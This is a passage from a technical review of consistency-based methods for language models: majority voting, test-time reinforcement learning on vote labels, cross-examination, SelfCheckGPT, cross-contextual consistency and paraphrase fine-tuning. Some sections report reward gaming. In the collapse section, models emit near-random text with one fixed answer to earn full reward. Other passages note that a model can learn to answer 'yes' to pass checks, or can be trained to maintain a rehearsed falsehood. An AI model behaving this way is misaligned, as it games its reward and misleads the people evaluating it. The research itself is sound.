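As the number of samples grows, the majority vote converges on the answer the model is most likely to give, whether or not it is correct. With more than two possible answers, the correct one can win even if its probability is below half. A correct answer with a 30% probability beats seven wrong answers with 10% each, but a correct answer with 45% loses to a single wrong answer with 55%.

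*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes two ways a vote can go wrong. The model's most likely answer may be wrong, or a small sample may happen to favour a less likely answer. Taking more samples fixes only the second problem.

### Is agreement evidence of correctness?

On hard questions, the answer a model is most likely to give is often wrong. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) drew 64 answers from each of two small models to each of 198 graduate-level science questions. Voting lowered the chance of a right answer on 56.6% of the questions for a Qwen model and on 65.7% for a Llama model. Average accuracy still rose slightly, from 34% to 37% for Qwen and from 27% to 31% for Llama, because voting greatly raised the chance of a right answer on a few questions. On the questions where the Llama model's samples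 agreed most, its majority answer was right 28.6% of the time, less often than on the questions where they agreed least.

Bahuguna also measured how strongly the Qwen model favored each answer it chose. When a sample disagreed with the majority, the chosen letter typically had hundreds of millions of times the probability of the next-best letter. Because each line of reasoning ended in near certainty, a single response gave little hint that the model's answers were split. Sampling again reveals the split, which is useful even when the majority answer is wrong.

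Agreement is more informative on tasks where wrong answers tend to differ from one another. Xiao, Bhattacharjya and colleagues (2025), in *The Consistency Hypothesis in Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models*, tested whether a model's correct responses resemble its other responses to the same input more than its incorrect ones do. They found this pattern to be common across eight datasets of question answering, summarisation and translation of questions into database queries, though its strength varied. The pattern is a tendency over many questions and can fail on a particular one.

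When a model reasons in writing before it answers, the wrong answers it still gives are more often identical. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested two Qwen3 models that can answer with or without a reasoning stage, which allowed a comparison with the same weights. He measured how often two independently sampled wrong answers to the same question matched. If a model gives five wrong answers to a question, three of them "12" and two "15", then 8 of the 20 ordered pairs match, a rate of 0.4. Reasoning raised this rate in all ten comparisons, for example from 0.30 to 0.49 for the larger model on competition mathematics and from 0.59 to 0.77 on ten-option questions from many subjects.

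Reasoning also made the models right more often. The share of questions on which fewer than half the samples were right fell from 37% to 14% on average. The two effects roughly cancelled out, so the overall benefit of voting changed little. Althoubi tried weighting votes by the model's confidence, testing 280 combinations of weighting method, model and dataset, and none reliably beat the plain vote.

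Better methods of choosing among the samples are limited too, because they can't select an answer the model didn't produce. Across three models in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026), a vote over 16 samples was right 78.4% of the time. When the vote was wrong, the correct answer was among the samples in 43% of cases and absent in the other 57%.

### Separate votes can contradict each other

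Majority votes on separate questions can contradict each other even when every sampled response is consistent. Suppose a model reads a contract dispute three times, and each time answers whether there was a valid contract, whether the defendant broke it, and whether the defendant is liable. The defendant is liable if and only if the first two answers are both "yes".

| | Valid contract? | Contract broken? | Liable? |
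|---|---|---|---|
| First reading | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second reading | Yes | No | No |
| Third reading | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | **No** |

The majority breaks the rule even though each reading obeys it. The example comes from courts with several judges. *The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory* (2014) traces it to 1986 work by Kornhauser and Sager, which List and Pettit later put in mathematical form. According to *The Smoothed Likelihood of Doctrinal Paradox* (2021), the field of judgement aggregation grew out of it.

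Taking more samples makes this contradiction more likely. If the three readings are equally likely, the model answers "yes" two-thirds of the time to each of the first two questions, but only one-third of the time to the third question, so a majority vote over many samples will almost always return the contradictory answers. The probabilities themselves allow no Dutch book, because a single distribution over the three readings produces them all. The contradiction appears only when the vote converts each probability into a "yes" or "no".

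Salla and colleagues, whose case files showed how often separate votes conflict, describe a variant that adds a logical filter before the vote. It discards any sampled answers that the solver finds incompatible with the answers already recorded, then votes among the rest. They present this variant as optional and report results only for the plain vote.

In the contract example, the filter produces a consistent record, but its contents depend on the order of the questions. If validity and breach come first, both get "yes". The solver then discards every "no" to liability, so liability also gets "yes", even though two-thirds of the samples answered "no". If liability comes first, it gets "no". Validity then gets "yes", and the solver discards every "yes" to breach, so breach gets "no". The same samples support both records equally well.

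### The vote as a training signal

Developers can also use the vote to train the model. In *Self-Consistency Preference Optimization* (2024), Prasad and colleagues trained models over several rounds to prefer consistent answers to inconsistent ones. Llama models with 8 billion parameters improved on school and competition mathematics and on logic puzzles without being given any correct answers. On the puzzles, the trained model outperformed several larger ones.

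Zuo and colleagues use reinforcement learning in *TTRL* (2025), which is short for test-time reinforcement learning. The model trains on the very questions it has to answer, without seeing their answers. For each question it produces $n$ responses with final answers $a_1, \dots, a_n$. The majority answer $\hat a$ stands in for the true one, and every response that matches it earns a reward:

$$\hat a = \arg\max_a \sum_{j=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[a_j = a], \qquad r_i = \mathbf{1}[a_i = \hat a]$$

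As before, the bracket is 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise. Suppose six of ten responses end in "12" and four in "15". The six each earn a reward of 1, and the four earn 0. The training algorithm compares each reward with the group's average of 0.6, so it makes responses ending in "12" more likely and those ending in "15" less likely, even if the true answer is 15.

Yang, Bian and colleagues (2026), in *Co-RL*, derive how fast this happens when each response is simply right or wrong. With three responses per question, their formula reduces to

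$$\frac{dp}{dt} = \eta\sqrt{2}\;p^2(1-p)^2(2p-1)$$

where $p$ is the probability of the right answer and $\eta$ the learning rate. The sign depends only on whether $p$ is above one half. A right answer that starts at 60% climbs towards certainty, and one that starts at 40% falls towards zero, at first at the same speed.

If each question evolved independently like this, training could at best make single answers as good as the initial vote, but the measured gains are larger. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) points out that TTRL raised the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's 64-sample vote from 66.4% to 85.2% on 500 competition problems. After training, even the model's single answers were more accurate than its original vote. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Liao, Röhrich and colleagues, 2026) reports that, on the same problems,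 TTRL raised the single-answer accuracy of a smaller Qwen model from 32.7% to 73.0% and that of a small Llama model from 4.4% to 40.0%. Some of the Qwen gains may have another cause, because Qwen models also improve with rewards unrelated to correctness.

### Collapse

The same reward can make a model less accurate if training continues. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained a Qwen mathematics model on majority votes over 32 responses per question and tested it on competition problems outside the training data. With two of the three training sets, its best accuracy matched that of a model trained on true answers. With the third and hardest, which had about 17,000 problems, accuracy rose, then fell after roughly 400 to 600 training steps.

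As accuracy fell, the reward jumped to its maximum. The model had begun to produce nearly random text followed by the same final answer to every problem, which earned full reward because all its responses agreed. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) gives the simplest example of such a collapse, a model that answers "0" to every problem.

Shafayat and colleagues tested three remedies for the collapse. Stopping training early works, but it takes some true answers to detect peak performance; answers for 1% of the training set were enough. Taking the votes from a fixed copy of the original model kept training stable, because the targets no longer changed with the model. Training only on the easiest third of the problems delayed the collapse, and the researchers could pick those problems without true answers by choosing the ones with the largest majorities.

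Small training sets also seem to protect against collapse. When Shafayat and colleagues trained the model on just 30 problems, it settled on a single answer to nearly every problem, but the answers differed between problems and accuracy stayed high. They suggest that once the responses to each problem agree, every response earns the same reward and the weights stop changing. With a steady supply of new problems, training keeps rewarding agreement, which the model can easily achieve by giving the same answer to everything. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) likewise reports that small datasets prevent collapse, and *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) derives a size threshold for the collapse of questions that share the same weights.

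### How an early lead becomes permanent

Even without collapse, each question ends up with one dominant answer. In *The Race Is Decided Early!*, Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026) trained three small models with majority-vote rewards on ten-option questions from many subjects. They counted a question as decided once an option reached a probability of 95%. In the runs that continued beyond that point, the dominant answer did not change for any of 1,792 decided questions.

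The outcome depends on a short race between the two leading options. Each step draws only a few responses, eight in the main experiments, so the second-placed option sometimes wins the vote by chance. The reward then makes that option more likely, which helps it win the next vote. In the simplest case, where training can adjust each option's score separately, the option that starts second wins with probability of about

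$$1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{\zeta_0}{\bar\sigma\sqrt{\eta}}\right)$$

where $\zeta_0$ is the logarithm of the ratio between the two starting probabilities, $\eta$ is the step size, $\bar\sigma$ measures the accumulated noise of the votes and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. At a tie, each option wins half the time. If the fraction in brackets is about 0.5, the second option wins 30% of the time, as it did in one of their simulated examples. Smaller steps average over more votes and favour the initial leader.

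In a real network, raising the score of one option also changes the scores of the others, which can give either of the two leading options an advantage. Hwang and colleagues measured these side effects before training and used them to predict the winners. Their predictions were more accurate than those of a statistical model they fitted to the outcomes afterwards.

For one of the Qwen models, the leading option was wrong and the second one was right on 113 of the 500 questions. On such questions, chance in the first few votes can determine whether the model becomes nearly certain of the right answer or a wrong one. The result also depends on the other questions in the training set. The initial leader won 68% of the time when 64 questions shared the same weights, compared with 83% when each question trained alone.

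High confidence after this kind of training is therefore weak evidence that the model had a settled belief beforehand. A model that now gives one answer 95% of the time may have been split almost evenly between two answers before training. The training gave it no new information about the subject, and a second run from the same starting weights could have made it favor the other answer just as strongly.

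### When wrong votes cancel out

Wilson and colleagues offer an explanation of why training on votes works as well as it does. Reinforcement learning adds up the gradients (the directions in which to change the weights) from a whole batch of questions and takes a single step along the sum. Wilson and colleagues estimate that a question's own gradient accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question. A wrong label therefore does little harm unless many wrong labels change the weights in the same direction.

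To test this, they sampled responses to mathematics problems from five models. For each model, they calculated two updates from the same responses, one rewarding the majority answer and one rewarding the true answer. They compared the directions of the two updates by their cosine, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones.

Even two updates from true labels point in somewhat different directions if they come from different problems. The researchers therefore split the problems into halves $A$ and $B$ and corrected for this noise. With $V$ for the vote update and $T$ for the true-label update, the corrected cosine is

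$$c = \frac{\cos(V_A, T_B)}{\sqrt{\cos(T_A, T_B)\,\cos(V_A, V_B)}}$$

| Model | True labels against true labels | Votes against true labels | Corrected cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0.842 | 0.834 | 0.998 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 0.606 | 0.600 | 0.999 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.799 | 0.818 | 1.010 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.371 | 0.360 | 0.997 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.438 | 0.399 | 1.013 |

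The estimates can slightly exceed 1 through sampling error. Apart from noise, the two updates point the same way on all five models.

This happens because gradients add like arrows, so the length of their sum depends on how well their directions agree. Suppose a batch has 256 problems, 77 of them (30%) have wrong labels, and each wrong label adds an error of length 1. If the errors point in unrelated directions, their sum has a length of only about $\sqrt{77} \approx 9$. If they all point the same way, it has a length of 77. True-label gradients are only weakly aligned. Wilson and colleagues measured an average cosine of 0.022 between pairs on one model, and at that value 256 gradients of length 1 add up to a length of about 41. Unrelated errors barely change the direction of that sum, but aligned errors are large enough to dominate it. As batches get larger, the useful signal grows faster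 than unrelated errors, but no faster than aligned ones.

A control experiment separated the number of errors from whether they followed a shared pattern. The researchers took the true labels for one model's responses and either flipped some at random or flipped a similar share by a rule, which marked the longest correct responses wrong and the shortest incorrect ones right.

| Share of labels flipped | Corrected cosine, random flips | Corrected cosine, common rule |
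|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.003 | 0.773 |
| 20% | 1.011 | 0.287 |
| 30% | 1.036 | −0.129 |

Random flips did not change the direction of the update. When errors followed the common rule, a 30% error rate was enough to turn the update slightly away from the right direction. The majority vote mislabelled only 7.5% of this model's responses, and its errors were no more aligned than those of a random reward.

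This account explains how a model can become more accurate than its own majority vote. In the first batch for one model, the majority was wrong on 76 problems, yet the combined update made the right answer more likely on 82% of them, because training on the other problems in the batch had that effect. The model's vote had also been wrong on 66 hard problems outside the training set. After 20 steps, the majority was right on 13 of them, about three times as many as repeated sampling alone would produce.

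It is also compatible with the lock-in Hwang and colleagues observed. Most of their runs trained on one question at a time, so no other questions diluted its errors. Wilson and colleagues used 256 varied problems per step and expect the cancellation to fail when a model revisits the same problems often enough for errors to accumulate.

Training on true labels still works better than training on majority votes. On the 500 competition problems, 20 steps of vote training raised the accuracy of a 64-sample vote from 74.7% to 77.2%, while 20 steps on true labels raised it to 84.5%. Vote training improved single answers far more, by about 24 percentage points, so its main effect was to make one response as good as a vote had been before. Doubling the batch did not clearly narrow the gap. The gap may be partly due to errors from successive steps being slightly aligned, which made them build up a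 little faster than unrelated errors would. The runs were short and used only one model.

The comparison of directions also excludes problems on which a model's responses were all right or all wrong, because true labels provide no update in those cases. When all the responses are wrong, vote training can still push the model towards a wrong answer, so the cosines near 1 provide little evidence about its effect on those problems.

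### Shared misconceptions

Wilson and colleagues expect majority votes to fail as a substitute for true labels where many questions share an error, such as a widely held misconception. For example, a model that treats Sydney as the capital of Australia may also give wrong answers about where the parliament sits, which city hosts the embassies and where a new prime minister takes office. The majority votes on these questions would all reward the same mistake, and a larger batch would not cancel it. Wilson and colleagues did not test such a case.

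The prediction matters for unified beliefs because a false belief that governs many answers would make the errors in those answers agree. Training on votes should correct scattered mistakes, which have no common source, but strengthen a mistake that the model makes consistently. In mathematics, the wrong answers cancel out, which suggests that most of them were slips specific to one problem rather than products of a shared false belief.

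Most of the evidence for vote training comes from mathematics, which suits the method unusually well because a program can compare final answers exactly, each problem has many possible wrong answers, and outside checks are available. Liao and colleagues had a second model turn each solution into a short program, ran the program, and gave extra votes to answers it confirmed. This raised one small model's accuracy on a hard competition from 15.8% with TTRL to 20.8%. Prasad and colleagues leave tasks without a single final answer, such as summarisation, to future work.

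Yang and colleagues instead reward each model for agreeing with the majority answer of a separately trained model. This helps if the second model makes different mistakes, and in their experiments training stayed stable where TTRL collapsed. But in some subjects, models tend to make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when several models missed a multiple-choice question, on average 87% of them picked the same wrong option. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4%.

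## What can cross-examining a model show about an answer?

A majority vote over a model's answers cannot expose a mistake that the model makes every time. In cross-examination, an examiner can look for such mistakes by changing the question. The examiner can ask what else would be true if the answer were right, ask the same thing in a different context, or ask the model to judge its own work.

### An examiner and an examined model

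Cohen, Hamri and colleagues (2023), in *LM vs LM*, took the idea from the courtroom, where a lawyer questions a witness in search of contradictory statements. One model makes a claim and another examines it. The same model can play both parts if it receives different prompts. The examination has three stages:

1. The examiner reads the claim and writes questions to check it. The examined model answers them one at a time.
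2. The examiner reads the answers and can ask follow-up questions. The program stops the exchange after five rounds.
3. The examiner rules the claim correct or incorrect. If its reply contains neither word, the claim fails.

Suppose a model has claimed that the Danube flows into the Mediterranean Sea. An invented examination might produce this record:

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Which country contains most of the Danube Delta? | Romania |
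| Which sea borders Romania? | The Black Sea |
| Does Romania have a Mediterranean coast? | No |

A river's delta lies at its mouth, so these answers imply that the mouth of the Danube is on the Black Sea. The examiner should rule the claim incorrect.

Cohen and colleagues tested GPT-3, ChatGPT and LLaMA-7B, all far weaker than today's models, on 1,000 questions from each of four collections. In the most accurate version, they examined each claim three times and rejected it if it failed at least two of the examinations. When GPT-3 examined its own claims this way, it rejected 71–78% of the false ones, depending on the collection, and 79–83% of the claims it rejected were false. Asking GPT-3 whether it was sure caught only 18–23% of the false claims.

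The researchers credit the follow-up questions with much of this success. On one collection, GPT-3's F1, which combines the two rates, fell from 78.0 to 68.3 without them. But a single examination with follow-up questions scored 68.5 there, so most of the gain seems to have come from combining three examinations.

Two features of the design make the rulings harder to interpret. The examined model's claim stays in the conversation during questioning, which may make later answers agree with it, as a stored mistake about poodles did in BeliefBank. The examiner's final prompt is also about whether the claim is correct rather than whether the answers conflict, so when ChatGPT examined the much less accurate LLaMA, it may have rejected some claims because it already had the right answer.

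Cohen and colleagues read 96 examinations to see where the method failed. In about 80% of the cases where the examiner accepted a false claim, the examined model had also answered at least one question wrongly. They suggest that in these cases the model has learned many false facts that fit together. For example, one model generated the false claim that an octahedron has eight vertices, or corners, when it has six. When asked how many vertices it has, the model again answered eight and added that three edges meet at each, which is true of a cube. A question about faces might have exposed the error, because a solid with eight corners and three edges at each has six faces, whereas an octahedron has eight.

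Claims without such support are easier to catch. The researchers also asked the models to invent false answers, such as that the Scottish village of Wanlockhead is the highest village in France. When GPT-3 cross-examined answers to trivia questions, it rejected 98.5% of the invented claims but only 72.1% of its own mistakes. The gap was about 16 percentage points on two other sets of questions, and there was no gap on the fourth.

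### Checks that repeat the same question

Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, proposed a simpler check that asks no new questions. A model writes a passage, then writes 20 more in response to the same prompt. For each sentence $i$ of the original, a language model judges whether each new passage supports it. The sentence's score is

$$S(i) = \frac{1}{20}\sum_{n=1}^{20} x_i^n$$

where $x_i^n$ is 0 if passage $n$ supports the sentence and 1 if it does not. If the original gives a physicist's birth year as 1952 and 14 of the 20 new passages fail to support that, the score is 0.7, which suggests that the model made the year up. Self-consistency sampling uses agreement to choose an answer, whereas SelfCheckGPT uses it to decide how far to trust one. Manakul and colleagues found that it detected false sentences better than methods based on GPT-3's token probabilities. *Do LLM hallucination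 detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (2026) still includes a version of it among the detectors it compares.

The check can miss errors that a model repeats consistently. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how common these errors are. They compared each wrong answer with 15 further samples and called the error self-consistent if all 16 had the same meaning. In larger Qwen and Llama models, errors that varied between samples were much rarer, but self-consistent errors were not.

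Tan and colleagues compared detectors by AUROC, the probability that a score ranks a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A detector that measures disagreement between samples reached 0.82–0.92 on errors that varied between samples, but only 0.36–0.54 on self-consistent errors. This follows almost from the definition, because a self-consistent error shows no disagreement while some right answers show a little, so the error looks at least as trustworthy. Internal probes trained on the same kind of question did better on self-consistent errors, at 0.75–0.86, but they also did worse on these than on errors that varied.

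Instead of resampling, one can reword the question or ask a second model. *SAC3* (2023) illustrates both methods with the question of whether 3691 is a prime number. Tan and colleagues found that a second model rarely shares a self-consistent error. Among the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made one, Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6%. The overlap may be much larger on multiple-choice questions, such as those on Colombian law. Adding a probe of a second model's activations raised the AUROC on self-consistent errors to 0.81–0.93. Consulting a second model helps establish whether an answer is true, but it draws on that model's knowledge and reveals no conflict among the first model's own answers.

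### Cross-Contextual Consistency

Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026), in *Is This Your Final Answer?*, keep the question fixed and vary the text before it. They call their measure Cross-Contextual Consistency, or C3. For each question, GPT-4.1 writes short sentences on the same topic that neither support nor contradict any answer. For example, the question "What EP did Rosalía release in 2019?" might follow the sentence "An artist might release an EP during any year of their career." A filter removes near-duplicates.

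The researchers then collect 30 answers to the plain question and 30 to the question with such a sentence in front. They compare the two sets with a distance called maximum mean discrepancy. When answers fall into separate categories, such as numbers or multiple-choice options, the score reduces to the following, apart from a small-sample correction:

$$\text{C3} = 1 - \frac{1}{2}\sum_a (p_a - q_a)^2$$

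Here $p_a$ is the share of plain-question answers that give $a$, and $q_a$ is the share that give $a$ after an added sentence. Suppose a model answers "317" 80% of the time and "22" 20% of the time, and the added sentences change this to an even split. Each share changes by 0.3, so C3 is $1 - \frac{1}{2}(0.09 + 0.09) = 0.91$. If the model always answered "317" to the plain question and always answered "22" after an added sentence, C3 would be 0.

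Wu and colleagues tested whether answers with high scores are more likely to be correct. They counted a question as answered correctly if at least half of the sampled answers were correct, and averaged the AUROC over 16 models.

| Benchmark | Voting agreement | Agreement across rewordings | C3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic word problems (SVAMP) | 0.861 | 0.841 | 0.917 |
| Biographies (FActScore) | 0.858 | 0.828 | 0.873 |
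| Programming (HumanEval) | 0.812 | 0.778 | 0.847 |
| Short factual questions (SimpleQA) | 0.792 | 0.773 | 0.823 |
| Common sense (CommonsenseQA) | 0.643 | 0.634 | 0.722 |
| High-school statistics (MMLU) | 0.577 | 0.547 | 0.597 |

Averaged across models, C3 beat voting agreement on every benchmark. On SimpleQA, C3 was better for ten models, but voting agreement was better for five, including GPT-4.1 and both Gemini models. Asking the models to state their own confidence gave results close to chance throughout.

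The score for high-school statistics, 0.597, is only a little better than guessing. Wu and colleagues found a cluster of statistics questions on which the models tended to give the same wrong answer with and without the added sentences, so no measure of stability can distinguish those answers from correct ones.

The content of the added text seems to matter less than its presence. When the researchers replaced the tailored sentences with random snippets from the web, the AUROC on SimpleQA was 0.801, still slightly above voting agreement. The tailored sentences also did not change the average number of right answers on the statistics questions. This rules out a general bias, but the sentences could still have helped on some questions and misled on others.

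The formula also gives high scores to some kinds of guessing. A model that guesses evenly among four options in both conditions produces two identical distributions, so its C3 is 1. Wu and colleagues tried a simpler score that avoids this problem, the probability that an answer from one condition matches an answer from the other. The guessing model scores 0.25 on this measure, which did about as well as C3 on SimpleQA, with an AUROC of 0.813.

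The evidence covers few of today's strongest models. The 16 models in the comparison came from the GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5, Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Mistral families. Because of the cost, the researchers ran models that reason at length, such as GPT-5, only on the statistics questions. C3 also examines one question at a time, so a high score shows that a model keeps its answer when irrelevant text is added, but not that it accepts what follows from that answer.

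### Producing something and then judging it

Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, ask a model to produce something with a stated property, then ask the same model whether its output has that property. In one test, the model has to write an invalid example of a concept and then judge whether the example is invalid. In another, it rewrites a multiple-choice question so that none of the original options is right, adds "none of the above", and then answers the new question. For instance, it could change "What is 3 + 5?" to "What is 3 + 15?" and keep the options 8, 9 and 10.

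The researchers ran 12 such tests on ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, using 491 concepts drawn from five benchmarks. Some tests are easier to pass by luck than others, so they rescaled the agreement rates:

$$\text{adjusted agreement} = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{chance}}{1 - \text{chance}}$$

A model that agrees with itself on 80% of yes-or-no judgements, where chance is 50%, therefore gets 0.6. The averages over all models varied widely between tests:

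| What the model had to produce | Adjusted agreement |
|---|---|
| An example with at least one false attribute | 0.91 |
| A valid example of a concept | 0.89 |
| A wrong answer with wrong reasoning | 0.79 |
| An invalid example of a concept | 0.67 |
| A right answer with right reasoning | 0.66 |
| A list of valid examples | 0.60 |
| A right answer with wrong reasoning | 0.58 |
| A right answer with incomplete reasoning | −0.08 |

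A low score does not show whether the model failed at producing the example or at judging it. A model asked for an invalid example may produce a valid one by mistake and then correctly judge it valid, which the test counts as inconsistent.

A high score can be misleading too. In all ten of the yes-or-no tests, "yes" counts as agreement, because even the test on invalid examples asks whether the example is invalid. A model that collapsed in the standard way, by answering "yes" to everything, would therefore score perfectly. Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that they have not separated consistency from a general tendency to agree. But that tendency cannot explain every result. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 1.00 when it had to include a false attribute in a list but −0.23 when every attribute had to be true. It seems to have judged the lists strictly, whether or not it had meant to include a false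 attribute.

### Do more consistent models make more clinical mistakes?

Mancoridis and Hitzig then compared consistency with medical errors. They used MedMistakes-Validated, a collection of 215 clinician-confirmed mistakes in models' medical advice. In one case, a patient with heart disease reported chest tightness, and the model discussed anxiety before giving urgent safety instructions. The researchers grouped the mistakes under 49 concepts, such as triage and epilepsy, and calculated how often each model repeated the mistakes in each group.

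The more consistent models repeated more of the mistakes, even after the researchers adjusted for scores on a medical exam. The regression coefficient was 1.116 on the log-odds scale, so a rise of 0.2 in adjusted agreement would multiply the odds of repeating a mistake by about 1.25. That would raise a 40% chance to about 45%. The researchers call this the consistency dilemma, because developers want models that apply a concept the same way each time.

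The analysis uses 440 model-concept pairs but has far fewer independent observations. The link between consistency and mistakes appears only when models are compared with each other. Within a single model, consistency on a concept did not predict mistakes on that concept (the coefficient fell to 0.147, with a p-value of 0.66). This part of the study excludes one of the ten models, so the finding appears to rest on a comparison of nine. Any other trait that differs between those nine, such as the length of their answers or their readiness to agree, could produce the same pattern. The reported p-value of 0.036 accounts for the grouping by model, but such corrections tend to give p-values that are too low when there are so few groups.

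The result also depends heavily on the test of incomplete reasoning. Without it, the coefficient falls to 0.617 and the p-value rises to 0.236. A model passes that test by answering "yes" when asked whether its own explanation is incomplete. If the answers reflect real judgement, then surprisingly, the models that were better at noticing gaps in their explanations repeated more clinical mistakes. A habit of answering "yes" would also raise a model's score, even if it noticed no gaps, but it is unknown whether that habit also leads to clinical mistakes.

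The clinical data are also thin. Many mistakes belong to several concepts, and when the researchers divided each mistake among its concepts, 63% of the 440 pairs had the equivalent of two mistakes or fewer. The study gives good reason not to assume that the more consistent of two models is safer, but it does not show that consistency causes mistakes or that training a model to be more consistent would add to them.

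### What do conflict and agreement prove?

If two answers break a consistency rule, at least one of them must be false, but only when the rule is correct and each question has one clear meaning. If a model answers the same question differently in different contexts, its answer is at least unstable.

A conflict between a model's answers does not show which one is false. Cohen and colleagues read examinations in which the examiner had rejected a correct claim, and in 45% of them the examined model had answered at least one other question wrongly. For example, a model could correctly claim that the Danube flows into the Black Sea but fail the examination because it wrongly placed the delta in Greece.

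Agreement is weaker evidence, and its strength depends on the questions. On trivia, 74% of GPT-3's claims were correct before any examination, and the published detection rates imply that about 91% of those that passed three examinations were correct. On PopQA, a harder collection of factual questions, the same calculation gives a rise from 44% to about 69%.

A false answer can survive questioning for several reasons:

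- **A stable error.** The model has learned something false, perhaps along with details that support it, as with the octahedron. Resampling will not reveal this. Other questions will, but only if they reach a point where the false details stop fitting the rest of the model's answers.
- **A rehearsed falsehood.** Someone has trained or instructed the model to maintain a false story. If the preparation covered the likely questions, the answers will fit together.
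- **A shared cue.** Every question follows the same misleading text, such as a user's remark that Sydney is the capital of Australia. The answers may agree because they all follow the remark. Asking the questions in separate conversations without it removes this explanation.

All of these are failures of the method when the goal is to learn whether an answer is true, but they matter differently when the goal is to learn whether the model has a unified belief. If a model treated Sydney as the capital across many different questions, in separate conversations and without prompting, that would be good evidence of a unified false belief. If a model said in one conversation that an octahedron has eight corners and in another that it has eight faces, it would not have a unified belief about octahedra, however firmly it repeated each number. The most useful questions for testing whether a belief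 is unified are therefore ones whose answers the model is unlikely to have learned together.

### Turning an examination into an enforcement method

Cross-examining a model only measures its consistency unless someone acts on the result. The simplest response is to withhold answers that fail. Xiao and colleagues describe this as selective generation, in which a system rejects the share of answers it has least confidence in. For GPT-3 on trivia, the detection rates imply that withholding every rejected claim would remove about 22% of all its claims, and about one in six of the removed claims would have been correct. The remaining answers would contradict each other less often, but only because the system had withheld the others.

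A system can also ask the model to revise the answer. Mancoridis and Hitzig give the example of a coding agent that writes a change to a program and then reviews it, and they describe the evidence on when such self-correction works as mixed. Revision can remove a conflict by changing the answer that was correct. A model that detects a conflict between eight corners and eight faces could make its answers consistent by changing the corners to six, which is right, or by changing the faces to six, which is wrong and would leave it describing a cube.

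Developers can also train a model on the answers that pass. Mancoridis and Hitzig mention models that generate labels for training data and then filter out the ones they judge invalid. As with training on majority votes, stable errors pass the filter, and training reinforces them.

Rewarding a model directly for passing can also teach it to answer "yes" every time, since that would pass the yes-or-no tests above. A developer who trains a model on an examination therefore needs different questions to find out whether the model has become more consistent or has only learned to pass.

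## How does fine-tuning make answers to related questions agree?

Consistency fine-tuning adjusts a model's weights to make its answers to related questions agree, so the model needs no solver or examiner when it answers. In the simplest case, the questions are paraphrases of each other, and the answers only have to match.

### Penalising differences between two wordings

Training lowers a loss, a number that is high when the model's output is bad. In 2021, Elazar and colleagues built ParaRel, a collection of reworded fill-in-the-blank sentences, and used a custom loss to train models to complete the different wordings consistently. In *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) used a loss of this type to train MedGemma-4B, a model that answers questions about medical images. Before this training, the model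 strongly favoured "yes" for one chest X-ray when asked "Is there pleural effusion?" but slightly favoured "no" when asked "Is pleural fluid present?" Both questions ask whether fluid has collected around the lungs.

Let $p$ be the probabilities of "yes" and "no" under the first wording and $q$ the probabilities under the second. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far apart they are:

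$$D(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_a p_a \log\frac{p_a}{q_a}$$

It is 0 when the two distributions are identical. Its value depends on which distribution comes first, so the loss averages both directions:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{agree}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[D(p \,\|\, q) + D(q \,\|\, p)\right]$$

If "yes" has a probability of 0.9 under one wording and 0.4 under the other, the two divergences are 0.55 and 0.75, and the loss is 0.65.

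When Sadanandan and Behzadan trained the model on this loss alone, it collapsed in the usual way, answering "Yes" to every question whatever the X-ray showed. Its accuracy fell to chance during the first pass through the training data.

They then added a term for accuracy, where $y$ is the correct answer and $\lambda$ was set to 1:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{agree}} - \lambda\,(\log p_y + \log q_y)$$

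If the correct answer to a question is "no", a model that puts 99% probability on "yes" under both wordings has an agreement loss of 0 but an accuracy term of 9.2. A model that puts 90% on "no" under one wording and 80% under the other has an agreement loss of 0.04 and an accuracy term of 0.33. The combined loss is lower for the second model, although its answers match less closely.

The researchers trained with both terms on 500 pairs of wordings and tested on 158 questions. The share of questions on which the answer changed with the wording fell from 14.6% to 4.4%. Accuracy fell from 84.2% to 82.3%, a difference of three questions. The improvement partly carried over to PadChest, a Spanish collection of X-rays from other patients, where the share of changed answers fell from 13.6% to 7.8%. This test used new images, but the relation between paired questions and the yes-or-no format were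 the same as in training.

The accuracy term could have produced some of this agreement, since a model that answers both wordings correctly gives the same answer to both. But consistency improved less when Sadanandan and Behzadan gave the accuracy term more weight, so the agreement term seems to have contributed.

They also compared training different groups of the network's layers, which process a question in sequence. Training layers 0 to 10 reduced the average gap in log-odds between wordings by 86%, compared with 80% for layers 15 to 19 and 63% for layers 25 to 33. The researchers suggest that changes to the early layers stop differences in wording from affecting later processing. If so, the answers to both wordings would have a common source, but this would not connect a question about fluid with a question about what the fluid implies.

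### Rewarding agreement within a group of paraphrases

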